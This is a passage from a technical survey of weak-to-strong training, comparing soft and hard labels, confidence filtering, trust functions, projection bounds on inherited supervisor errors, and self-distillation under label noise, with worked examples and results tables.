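Clamping, unlike temperature, can make unequal confidences equal. When the supervisor in the ten-input example is surer of its mistakes, limits of 0.4 and 0.6 reduce its confidence in them from 0.9 to 0.6, and the average label for the true class rises from 0.40 to 0.52. The student then chooses the right class, as it would with hard labels. The wider limits of 0.2 and 0.8 raise the average to only 0.44, so the student still chooses the wrong class.

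If nearly all the labels are close to 0 or 1, as they were here after step-by-step reasoning, narrow clamping turns them into hard labels with heavy label smoothing. The clamping changes few of the preference model's decisions but limits how far apart it scores two replies. To fit a label of 0.99, the model must score one reply 4.6 higher than the other, compared with only 0.4 higher for a label of 0.60. This smaller difference may be why training gave the chatbot less reward for extreme responses.

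Another option was to sample several chains of reasoning for each comparison and average their answers. This would give a soft label even when the model seems certain each time, but labelling would take several times as much compute.

### Training on only the confident labels

Researchers can also discard doubtful labels instead of changing them. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles, though these experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned.

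A rough calculation suggests why the benefit disappears. If a calibrated supervisor is 95% sure of its most confident tenth of labels, 5% of those labels are wrong. Keeping only that tenth cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 5% when the supervisor's overall accuracy is 60%, but only from 20% to 5% when it is 80%. In both cases the student loses nine tenths of its data. Soft labels already give the discarded examples little weight, so filtering them out helps less than it would with hard labels.

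The remaining examples are also likely to be the easy ones. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on average, but they did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse.

Filtering relies even more on the supervisor's confidence than soft labels do. In the ten-input example, a filter that keeps only labels at 0.9 keeps the six correct labels if the supervisor is surer of its correct answers, but only the four wrong ones if it is surer of its mistakes.

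### Learning when to trust a label

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network, the trust function, to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer, rather than the output probabilities, which may not be the best guide to correctness. Training requires correct labels, but these can come from a different dataset of the same type. For general knowledge, they trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others.

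The student then trains on the labels with the highest trust scores. In the general knowledge and chess tasks, it learns only from the supervisor's chosen answer, so the supervisor's confidence affects the student only through which examples are selected. The researchers compared this method with selecting the same number of examples at random or by the probability the supervisor assigned to its answer. The table shows the students' test accuracy in percent for some of the public models the researchers used.

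| Task | Supervisor and student | Random selection | Output confidence | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
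| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The trust function usually did better than output confidence, although output confidence was slightly better for one of the chess students. On the MATH problems, selection by output confidence was worse than random selection. On general knowledge, output confidence improved when the supervisor first saw five worked examples. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo student then reached 77.9%, which closed about half of the gap to the trust function. Asking the supervisor to state its confidence in words was less reliable, and the largest chess student reached only 33.4% with that method.

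A good filter can extract useful labels even from a very poor supervisor. The Qwen chess supervisor solved only 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that the trust function selected were correct. The largest student also did better than a student trained on the same number of correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles, so avoiding wrong labels explains only part of the students' gains.

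The trust function favoured easier puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether this explained its benefit by using random selections with the same mix of difficulty. Matching the difficulty raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function. The 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 35.9%, so easiness cannot explain the gain there. When they replaced the selected labels with the dataset's own, the largest student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%, partly because some moves that the dataset counts as wrong are strong alternatives.

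The comparison between the trust function and output confidence is somewhat uneven, because the trust function learned from correct labels and output confidence used none. A fairer test would give both methods the same labels, which could be used, for example, to adjust the supervisor's confidence by topic. In a separate chess test, a trust function trained on 100 labelled examples had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 (0.5 is guessing), and one trained on 50,000 examples reached 0.96.

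The researchers also used some correct labels from the target tasks. For general knowledge, they set the number of selected examples by counting how many of the supervisor's labels were right. For practical use, they propose setting a trust threshold with a small labelled sample from the target task. When they aimed for at most 10% wrong labels, this method kept 16.1% of the examples, which is within the range Burns and colleagues tried.

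The trust function also has to be trained on tasks similar to those it is used on. When trained on chess, it had an area under the curve of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions.

### Confident mistakes that both models share

All of these methods depend on some sign that a label may be wrong, such as low confidence or an unusual internal state. A supervisor and a student that learned from similar text may both be confident in the same false belief. The supervisor then gives the wrong answer a high probability, and the student has no pretrained knowledge that would favour the right one. A confidence filter keeps the label. Soft labels strengthen the student's false belief, as does an auxiliary loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions.

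Combining the supervisor's and student's confidences can make the problem worse. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, Burns and colleagues had some success with training targets proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities adds log-odds, so this is a log-odds vote. If both models give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the combined target is 0.988. This is justified only if their errors are independent, an assumption Berend and Kontorovich call truly restrictive.

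More supervisors don't help if they make the same mistakes. If five models are each right 70% of the time and always agree, their shared answer is also right 70% of the time. A log-odds vote that treats them as independent would give that answer a probability of 98.6%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed. This raised the largest OLMo student's accuracy on general knowledge from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered the largest Qwen student's from 86.0% to 85.1%.

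A trust function could in principle detect a mistake that both models share, because its training labels come from outside them. Its training data would have to include similar mistakes, correctly labeled. If the people who provide the labels hold the same false belief, the trust function learns to trust that belief too. A sample of reliable labels can show how often the supervisor is confidently wrong, but not which of the remaining labels are mistakes.

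## Which supervisor errors a student can absorb, and what thresholding does to them

A student can fail to learn some of its supervisor's errors because it has no way to express them. If the supervisor gives different labels to two inputs that look identical to the student, the student still has to give both the same output. It therefore cannot reproduce the difference, even if nothing in its pretraining shows which label is wrong.

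### The student as a projection

As before, the supervisor's output is g = f + e, where f is the correct function and e is the error function. We can treat each function as a vector with one entry per input, and define the squared distance between two functions as their average squared difference over all inputs. Then ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error.

The student can represent only some functions. If researchers freeze a pretrained model and train a single linear layer on top of it, for example, the student can represent all weighted sums of the model's features and nothing else. These functions form a flat space inside the space of all functions. With squared loss and unlimited labels, training finds the point in this flat space that lies closest to g. In geometry, that point is the orthogonal projection of g, written Pg. Projection is linear, so

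Pg = Pf + Pe

If the student can represent the correct function, then Pf = f and the student's output is f + Pe. Its error function is Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. This is the transmitted error. The remainder, e − Pe, is perpendicular to everything the student can represent, and training filters it out. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²

The left side is the supervisor's error and the first term on the right is the student's error, so the last term is the student's gain over its supervisor. This gain also equals the student's misfit with its labels, because g − Pg = (f + e) − (f + Pe) = e − Pe. The student can fit f perfectly, so any part of the labels it doesn't fit must be supervisor error.

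For example, four equally likely inputs have the correct values 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the supervisor's soft labels for them are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The student cannot distinguish input 1 from input 2, or input 3 from input 4, so it learns the average label of each pair.

| Input | Correct value | Soft label | Student | Supervisor's error | Transmitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
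| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Mean square | | | | 0.105 | 0.0725 |

The student's misfit is 0.0325, exactly the difference between its error and the supervisor's. The student is further from the truth than the supervisor on inputs 1 and 3 but closer on inputs 2 and 4. It classifies all four inputs correctly, while the supervisor gets input 2 wrong.

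### Misfit as a measure of gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version. The student's possible functions need not form a flat space, only a convex set. The equality then becomes an inequality:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof uses the same geometry. Let s be the function the student learns, the point in the set closest to g. The set is convex and contains both s and f, so it contains the line segment between them. No point on this segment is closer to g than s is, so the angle at s between the directions to f and to g is at least 90 degrees. In the triangle formed by s, f and g, the square of the side opposite this angle is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The opposite side is the supervisor's error, and the other two are the student's error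 and the misfit.

The theorem holds for any supervisor, but its conditions on the student are strict. The loss must be the squared loss, the student must be able to represent the correct function, and training must find the true minimum over the whole distribution of inputs. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two conditions, which adds error terms. One grows with the student's error when trained on correct labels. Another shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

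In tests of the result on 100 artificial regression tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. This held even when the student's output was passed through a sigmoid or another nonlinear function, which breaks the convexity assumption.

The match was looser with real data. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were eight much smaller versions of it. The theorem implies that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so Charikar and colleagues proposed choosing the student with the lowest upper bound. The table gives the result for three datasets of molecular properties.

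| Dataset | Lowest bound | Error of the student chosen | Error of the best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on two of the three datasets, but the chosen student's error was above the supposed bound on all three. Two of the bounds were negative, which a squared error cannot be. The misfit was therefore larger than the actual gain, by about 2.3 on ESOL, and the extra error terms were too large to ignore.

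A large misfit can even mean that the student got worse. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their artificial tasks, so that the model with better features supervised the one with worse features, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same happened without a swap when both models had learned their features from very little data, because the larger network then had the worse features and was in practice the weaker model.

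### Extensions to cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which squared distances are the wrong geometry. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to all Bregman divergences. To construct one, take a strictly convex function ψ and draw its tangent at a point y. The divergence from x to y is the height of ψ above this tangent at x:

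D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

The Bregman divergence is the squared distance (x − y)² when ψ(x) = x², and the KL divergence when ψ is the negative entropy. All Bregman divergences satisfy a version of the Pythagorean inequality for convex sets, so the argument about the gain applies to them too.

For the KL divergence, however, the student has to train with the reverse KL, and logistic classifiers on fixed features do not form a convex set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address the lack of convexity by training k logistic layers together and using a weighted average of their outputs, which leaves an error term that vanishes as k grows. In their tests on language and image data, the misfit described the gain well with about 100 layers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption, which adds a term to the result. For a convex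 set, this term is never harmful, and the result reduces to that of Charikar and colleagues.

For the usual direction of the KL divergence, the guarantee needs another condition. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied regression with outputs between 0 and 1, which they rescaled over all inputs to form a probability distribution. Let r be the correct value divided by the student's output. Then r − 1 − log r is zero when the student is exactly right and grows as its output moves away from the correct value in either direction. The student improves by at least its misfit if its output minus the supervisor's, weighted by this quantity and summed over all inputs, is zero or negative. Roughly, where the student is far from the truth, its output should be no higher than the supervisor's. Training does not ensure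 this, and in artificial tasks the gain was sometimes smaller than the misfit.

For classification, Yao and colleagues prove only that the student's error lies within C√m of the supervisor's, where m is the misfit and C is a constant. A student that matches its labels almost perfectly therefore cannot be much better or much worse than its supervisor, while a student with a large misfit might be either. In one test, GPT-2-XL learned from the labels of the smallest GPT-2 model, which was 90.95% accurate. After three epochs instead of one, the student's accuracy had fallen below its supervisor's.

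### Why an accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice

If the student filters out some of the supervisor's error, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. In the four-input setting, suppose supervisor A gives the labels 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Its mean squared error is 0.04, and the student inherits all of it because A gives both inputs in each pair the same label. Supervisor B gives the labels 1, 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Its error is slightly larger, 0.045, but half of it comes from differences within the pairs, which the student filters out. The student therefore inherits only 0.0225 from B, compared with 0.04 from A.

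Li and Cai prove that this can happen whenever the student is a linear learner trained with squared loss. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. Weighting several supervisors by their own errors can make the student's excess error arbitrarily many times what it would be under the best weighting.

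They also drop the assumption that the student can represent the correct function. Even with correct labels, the student then has an error of at least ‖f − Pf‖², written A, and its gain over the supervisor becomes

gain = ‖e − Pe‖² − A

This gain no longer equals the misfit, because the student now fails to fit some of the truth in the labels as well as some of the error. Li and Cai construct a case in which two different correct functions are compatible with the same supervisor outputs. The misfit is 1 for both, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other. Unlabelled data cannot show which function is correct, so without some correct labels, no procedure can reliably tell whether the student has improved on the supervisor.

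The results apply to exact projections, to linear layers trained with a penalty on large weights, and to linear layers trained by gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early. The latter two shrink some directions of the error without removing them, much as in the linear model of Nagarajan and colleagues. They also shrink the correct function a little, and the supervisor's errors can partly cancel that shrinkage.

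Full fine-tuning of a language model is not linear. It changes the model's features during training, and so changes which errors the student can represent most easily. Starting from pretrained weights in the final layer also adds an offset that does not depend on the labels. The exact formulas therefore don't apply to most weak-to-strong experiments.

### How thresholding changes the error

These results take the labels as given and describe how the student filters their errors. Thresholding changes the errors themselves, before the student is trained. In the four-input example, the hard labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The errors on inputs 1, 3 and 4 disappear, but the error on input 2 grows from −0.6 to −1. The student then learns 0.5 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

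| | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the labels | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| Transmitted error | 0.0725 | 0.125 |
| Error filtered out (gain and misfit) | 0.0325 | 0.125 |
| Share transmitted | 69% | 50% |

Thresholding lowers the share of the error that passes to the student from 69% to 50%, but raises the amount, so the student is worse off with hard labels. The student's gain over its labels is almost four times as large with hard labels, but only because those labels were further from the truth. Gain in squared error is therefore a misleading way to compare the two kinds of label. PGR based on accuracy avoids this problem because thresholding does not change the supervisor's accuracy.

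The order of training and thresholding matters because thresholding is not linear. If we train the student on soft labels and threshold its outputs afterwards, it classifies all four inputs correctly. If we threshold the labels before training, the student outputs exactly 0.5 on inputs 1 and 2, which favors neither class.

Thresholding can also help. Supervisors A and B label all four inputs correctly but with less than full confidence, so thresholding their labels removes every error. The student makes the same decisions with soft or hard labels, but with hard labels its probabilities match the truth.

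Thresholding can reduce the transmitted error while increasing the error in the labels. Suppose ten inputs of class 1 look alike to the student, and the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 on seven of them and 0.3 on the other three. The soft labels have a mean squared error of 0.21 and the hard labels 0.30. The student learns the average label, which is 0.58 for the soft labels and 0.70 for the hard ones, so the transmitted error falls from 0.18 to 0.09. The student chooses class 1 with either kind of label, because the supervisor is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

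If all the inputs that look alike to the student have the same wrong label, there are no correct labels to outweigh the mistakes. Changing the soft label of input 1 from 0.9 to 0.4 makes the supervisor wrong about both inputs in the first pair. The soft labels now transmit an error of 0.19 and the hard labels 0.50. The student can represent the hard labels 0, 0, 0 and 0 exactly, so it repeats both mistakes with complete confidence.

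### Learnable errors and random errors

Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects the student, in a setup close to the projection model. They trained logistic classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors used only the first k features and trained on 10,000 correct labels. The student used all the features and trained on a supervisor's hard labels for the other 13,000 examples.

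The student could copy any of these supervisors exactly by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked. As the projection model would suggest, it hardly improved on its supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights. Thresholding did not stop the student from learning the supervisor's errors, because hard labels preserve the supervisor's decision boundary. In the two-weight example too, the student could copy the boundary from enough hard labels near it.

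For comparison, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. The student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. No combination of features predicts which labels are flipped, so with enough examples the flips largely average out.

A third experiment combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the hard labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student performed almost exactly as well as the supervisor had before the flips. It filtered out the random errors and kept the ones it could represent, even though both kinds appear in the training data as wrong classes with nothing to mark them.

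Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole models on several language tasks. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model, but chose which ones to flip in different ways:

- random inputs
- the longest inputs
- the shortest inputs
- the inputs on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the inputs on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

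The results varied widely, although all the labels were equally accurate. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model as the supervisor, they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. When the errors fell on the longest inputs, students learned them much faster. Length is easy for a student to detect, so a supervisor that misjudges long answers would pass that error on through its hard labels.

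In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the weak model thought the answer was correct. The student could then fit its labels by reading this sentence, without any knowledge of science or ethics. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the auxiliary confidence loss, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, and the new results varied widely between tasks. In terms of the projection model, the added sentence gives the student a feature from which it can reproduce every wrong decision.

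The projection model also suggests that a larger student should inherit more errors, because it can represent more functions. Burns and colleagues observed the opposite in their main experiments on language tasks, where larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes. The model describes a student that fits unlimited labels as well as it can, whereas these students started with extensive knowledge of the tasks and trained briefly on limited data. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models under such conditions. If future models imitate humans more easily, their behavior could be closer to the results of the test with the added sentence.

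Thresholding can correct the supervisor's confidence where its decision is right, but it cannot correct a wrong decision. It also does not make a systematic mistake harder to learn, since the wrong labels still fall on the same long answers or the same side of the supervisor's boundary. What the student learns in those cases changes only if those inputs get different labels, the student cannot or does not fit the pattern, or training stops before the student fits it.

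### Supervisors and students that make different mistakes

In ordinary fine-tuning, researchers cannot list the errors that a student is able to represent, but they can measure how similar the supervisor's answers are to the student's before weak-to-strong training begins. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures this similarity with CAPA. CAPA compares the probability that two models would give the same answer, if each drew one at random from its own distribution, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and higher values mean that their mistakes overlap more.

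In one study, researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Students gained more from training when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the accuracy gap between the models, and controlling for it shrank the correlation to −0.35. The result doesn't establish that dissimilarity causes the gain, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

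Goel and colleagues also split the test inputs by whether the supervisor was right and whether the same strong model, when trained on correct labels, was right. Where only the strong model was right, the weakly trained student gave the correct answer 71.9% of the time. The tasks were binary, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some answers that the model trained on correct labels got wrong. These students trained with the auxiliary confidence loss, and plain fine-tuning might pass on more of the supervisor's mistakes.

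## When thresholding removes noise from the supervisor's labels

Thresholding can remove noise when the supervisor learned from labels that were partly wrong. The supervisor's decisions may be more accurate than those labels, but its probabilities still reflect the wrong ones. Thresholding removes this noise by passing on only the decisions. It cannot correct the supervisor's mistakes, because it never changes a decision.

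Theorists mostly study this effect in self-distillation, where supervisor and student are the same kind of model and train on the same inputs. The student has no information that the supervisor lacked, so any improvement must come from the labels. In weak-to-strong training, the strong student could first train on the weak labels and then self-distill by training again on its own predictions.

### Refitting a model to its own predictions

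Let X be a matrix with one row of features per training input, and y the list of labels. Least squares chooses the weights

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The model's predictions on the training inputs are Xw. Fitting a second model to these predictions gives

w′ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xw) = w

A second model trained on the first model's soft labels is identical to the first. The first fit already projected the labels onto the set of functions the model can represent, so a second projection has no effect. Thresholded predictions usually lie outside this set, so refitting to them can change the model.

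For example, suppose the correct class is the sign of the first of two features, and one of six training labels is wrong. Least squares gives the two features weights of 0.67 and 0.50.

| Input | Correct class | Given label | Prediction | Thresholded prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1.17 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +0.67 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | +0.17 | +1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −0.17 | −1 |
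| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −0.67 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1.17 | −1 |

The model predicts the correct sign on (1, −1) despite the wrong label, but that label still gives the second feature a nonzero weight when it should be 0. On a new input (1, −2), the model predicts −0.33, which has the wrong sign. Refitting to the soft predictions returns the same weights, so the mistake remains. The thresholded predictions are correct on all the training inputs, and refitting to them gives weights of 1 and 0, which is the correct rule.

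Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights, removes the fixed point. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, derive the new weights as

w′ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX w

where I is the identity matrix. Each refit now shrinks the weights, and shrinks them most in directions where the inputs vary least. In the example with λ = 2, each refit multiplies the first weight by 6/8 and the second by 4/6. The unwanted second weight falls faster, and after three refits to soft labels the model gets (1, −2) right. Thresholded labels achieve this in one refit. The soft labels help only because the correct rule uses the feature that varies more. If it used the other feature, repeated refitting would shrink the correct weight faster, much as early stopping does in the linear model of Nagarajan and colleagues.

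### Retraining on hard labels

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that retraining on thresholded predictions can improve accuracy under random label noise. Their data contain two classes with a gap between them, and each training label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The classifier's weight vector is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The researchers then replace all the given labels with the classifier's own decisions and compute the average again.

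The first classifier is most reliable on inputs far from the boundary, where it can fix many wrong labels. The new labels are then more accurate than the old ones, and the second average is closer to the correct direction. With n examples, d features and a fraction p of the labels wrong, the lower bound on the first classifier's error falls exponentially with n(1 − 2p)²/d. The main term in the upper bound on the second classifier's error falls with n(1 − 2p)/d. The difference is largest when the labels are very noisy. If 45% of them are wrong, 1 − 2p is 0.1 and its square is 0.01.

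The guarantee applies when n and d are both large, p is close enough to one half, and n lies in a certain range. Leaving out constants and the effect of the gap between the classes, n must be at least

d/(1 − 2p)² × log(d/(1 − 2p)²)

and at most d²/(1 − 2p)². The lower limit reflects a real requirement, because the first classifier has to be more accurate than its labels for its decisions to be worth copying. Das and colleagues think that the upper limit may come only from their method of proof.

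How much retraining helps also depends on how well separated the classes are. In a simulation with 50 features, 300 examples and 40% wrong labels, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were well separated. When they were closer together, accuracy stayed at 68%.

The researchers also tested retraining on neural networks, using labels they had deliberately corrupted. Such corruption protects privacy because nobody can be sure that a person's recorded label is the true one. They compared retraining on all the model's decisions with retraining on only those that matched the given label. The table shows accuracy in percent.

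| Dataset | Given labels correct | Test accuracy before retraining | Retrained on all decisions | Retrained on matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| AG News | 35.5 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 81.0 |

(AG News is a set of news articles in four categories. Its share of correct labels follows from the amount of noise added.)

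Keeping only the examples where the model's decision matched the given label worked better throughout, even when few examples remained. In the noisier CIFAR-100 test, the two matched on only 11% of the training images, but 76% of those labels were correct. A match between two largely independent sources on one class out of 100 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

More accurate labels do not explain every gain. In the less noisy CIFAR-100 test, the model's decisions on the training images were 66.5% accurate, compared with 68.1% for the given labels, yet retraining on all of those decisions raised test accuracy by 1.2 points. The experiments compare retraining on hard labels with no retraining, so they don't establish an advantage over soft labels. For most tests, the researchers used a set of correctly labelled examples to choose training settings and decide when to stop.

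### Soft labels against the same noise

Soft labels can also remove random noise, sometimes where hard labels could not. Das and Sanghavi analysed logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on two classes in which a share p of the labels is wrong. They assume that data is unlimited, that inputs of different classes have features at right angles, and that any two inputs of the same class are equally similar. For a certain range of p, the supervisor repeats every wrong label, but a student trained on its soft labels classifies every input correctly.

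Solving their equations for 40% wrong labels and one penalty strength shows how this happens. These are the probabilities each model gives to the true class.

| | Correctly labelled inputs | Wrongly labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Student | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The supervisor has fitted the wrong labels only weakly, because the mislabelled inputs resemble others with correct labels. The student's predictions for the two groups are closer together, which raises the probability of the correct label above one half for the mislabelled inputs. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, although the student is less confident than the supervisor on the correctly labelled inputs.

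Thresholding would prevent this improvement. The supervisor's decisions match the labels it was trained on, so a student trained on them with the same penalty would become the same model. Training on hard labels therefore reaches a fixed point whenever a model reproduces all its training labels. Soft labels also help only at some error rates. With few enough wrong labels, the supervisor is already right about everything, and with too many, the student also repeats every wrong label. At this penalty strength, the theorem guarantees the gain for p between 0.375 and 0.461.

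Das and Sanghavi tested soft labels on image datasets by training a final layer on the fixed features of a pretrained network. They corrupted some labels at random. In one version, they replaced labels only with those of similar classes, such as one kind of fish for another. The table shows the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points.

| Share of labels corrupted | Caltech-256, any class | CIFAR-100, any class | CIFAR-100, similar classes |
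|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 4.19 |

Soft labels gave no benefit without label noise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's probabilities are useful in themselves. With label noise, the gain from soft labels was larger when the wrong labels came from similar classes. Such errors follow a pattern, but they can still average out because, at 50% corruption, the correct class is four times as common as any one of the four similar classes.

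When the original labels are still available, the student can train on a mixture of the two,

target = ξ × prediction + (1 − ξ) × given label

where ξ is the weight on the supervisor's prediction. In linear regression, increasing ξ from 0 to 1 reduces the error due to label noise but adds bias, because the weights shrink further. With very noisy labels, the best ξ can be above 1, which moves the student away from the given labels. In the six-input example with λ = 2, the first model predicts 0.17 for the mislabelled input. A weight of 1.5 changes its target to 0.75, since subtracting half of a wrong −1 adds 0.5. On Caltech-256 with half the labels corrupted, a weight of 1.5 increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points.

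### Soft and hard labels at their best settings

A fair comparison has to give each kind of label its best training settings, since a penalty that suits one may not suit the other. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) did this for linear classifiers in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*. Their data come from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with some labels flipped at random. They let the numbers of examples and features grow together at a fixed ratio, which let them calculate the test error without running many simulations. For each kind of label, they chose the supervisor and student penalties that gave the lowest error, and for soft labels they also chose the temperature.

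They first asked whether the supervisor's probabilities help when there is no noise to remove. In a linear model with squared loss, the gain was below 0.4 percentage points for every dataset size and amount of overlap they tried. It was most visible with few examples and little overlap.

Takanami and colleagues then added label noise and compared soft and hard labels in logistic regression. With both kinds of label, self-distillation helped most when the labels were noisy and the datasets fairly large, and in most of that region hard labels did nearly as well as soft ones. Soft labels clearly did better than hard ones when data were scarce or labels were mostly correct, but self-distillation helped little overall in those cases. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from correcting labels, and that hard labels are enough for this.

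The comparison slightly favours soft labels because a very low temperature turns them into hard labels, so the best soft labels can never do worse than the best hard ones. Soft labels at an ordinary temperature might do worse. Choosing settings by their true test error also requires correct labels, which may not exist in weak supervision.

The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous. Takanami and colleagues found that its predictions agreed well with simulations. They also trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, using the fixed features of a pretrained ResNet-18. Self-distillation raised accuracy by about 5% at intermediate dataset sizes and hardly at all at large ones, where the first classifier had already averaged out most of the noise. Hard labels gave a substantial part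 of the gain, and the advantage of soft labels grew as the dataset shrank. With the better features of a ResNet-50, the pattern was similar but the gains were smaller.

In the squared-loss model with large datasets, three rounds of the process reduced the error almost to the level reached by training on correct labels. But with very strong penalties and too few examples for the amount of overlap, repeating the process endlessly left the classifier guessing at random. The useful signal peaked in the first few rounds while the noise in the weights kept growing, so it was best to stop early.

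### New inputs and a noisy student

Self-distillation on the same inputs is a special case. Weak-to-strong students train on inputs the supervisor has not seen, as do students in pseudo-labelling, where a model labels new data for further training. Most pseudo-labelling methods in image recognition use hard labels, according to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024). Hard labels push the model towards confident predictions, which tends to move its boundary into the gaps between clusters of similar inputs. This helps when the clusters match the classes.

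One very large experiment of this kind mainly used soft labels. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet and used it to label images from a collection of 300 million. A student at least as large then trained on both these labels and the original correct ones. After three rounds, the final student reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained without the extra images.

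Xie and colleagues faced the same fixed point as in least squares, where a student that already matches its teacher gets no gradient from soft labels and so learns nothing from new images. They avoided it by making the student's task harder, which is an alternative to thresholding. The teacher labelled clean images, while the student saw distorted versions of them and had parts of its network switched off at random during training. With 130 million new images, this raised a mid-sized network's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without the added noise on those images, the student reached only 84.3%.

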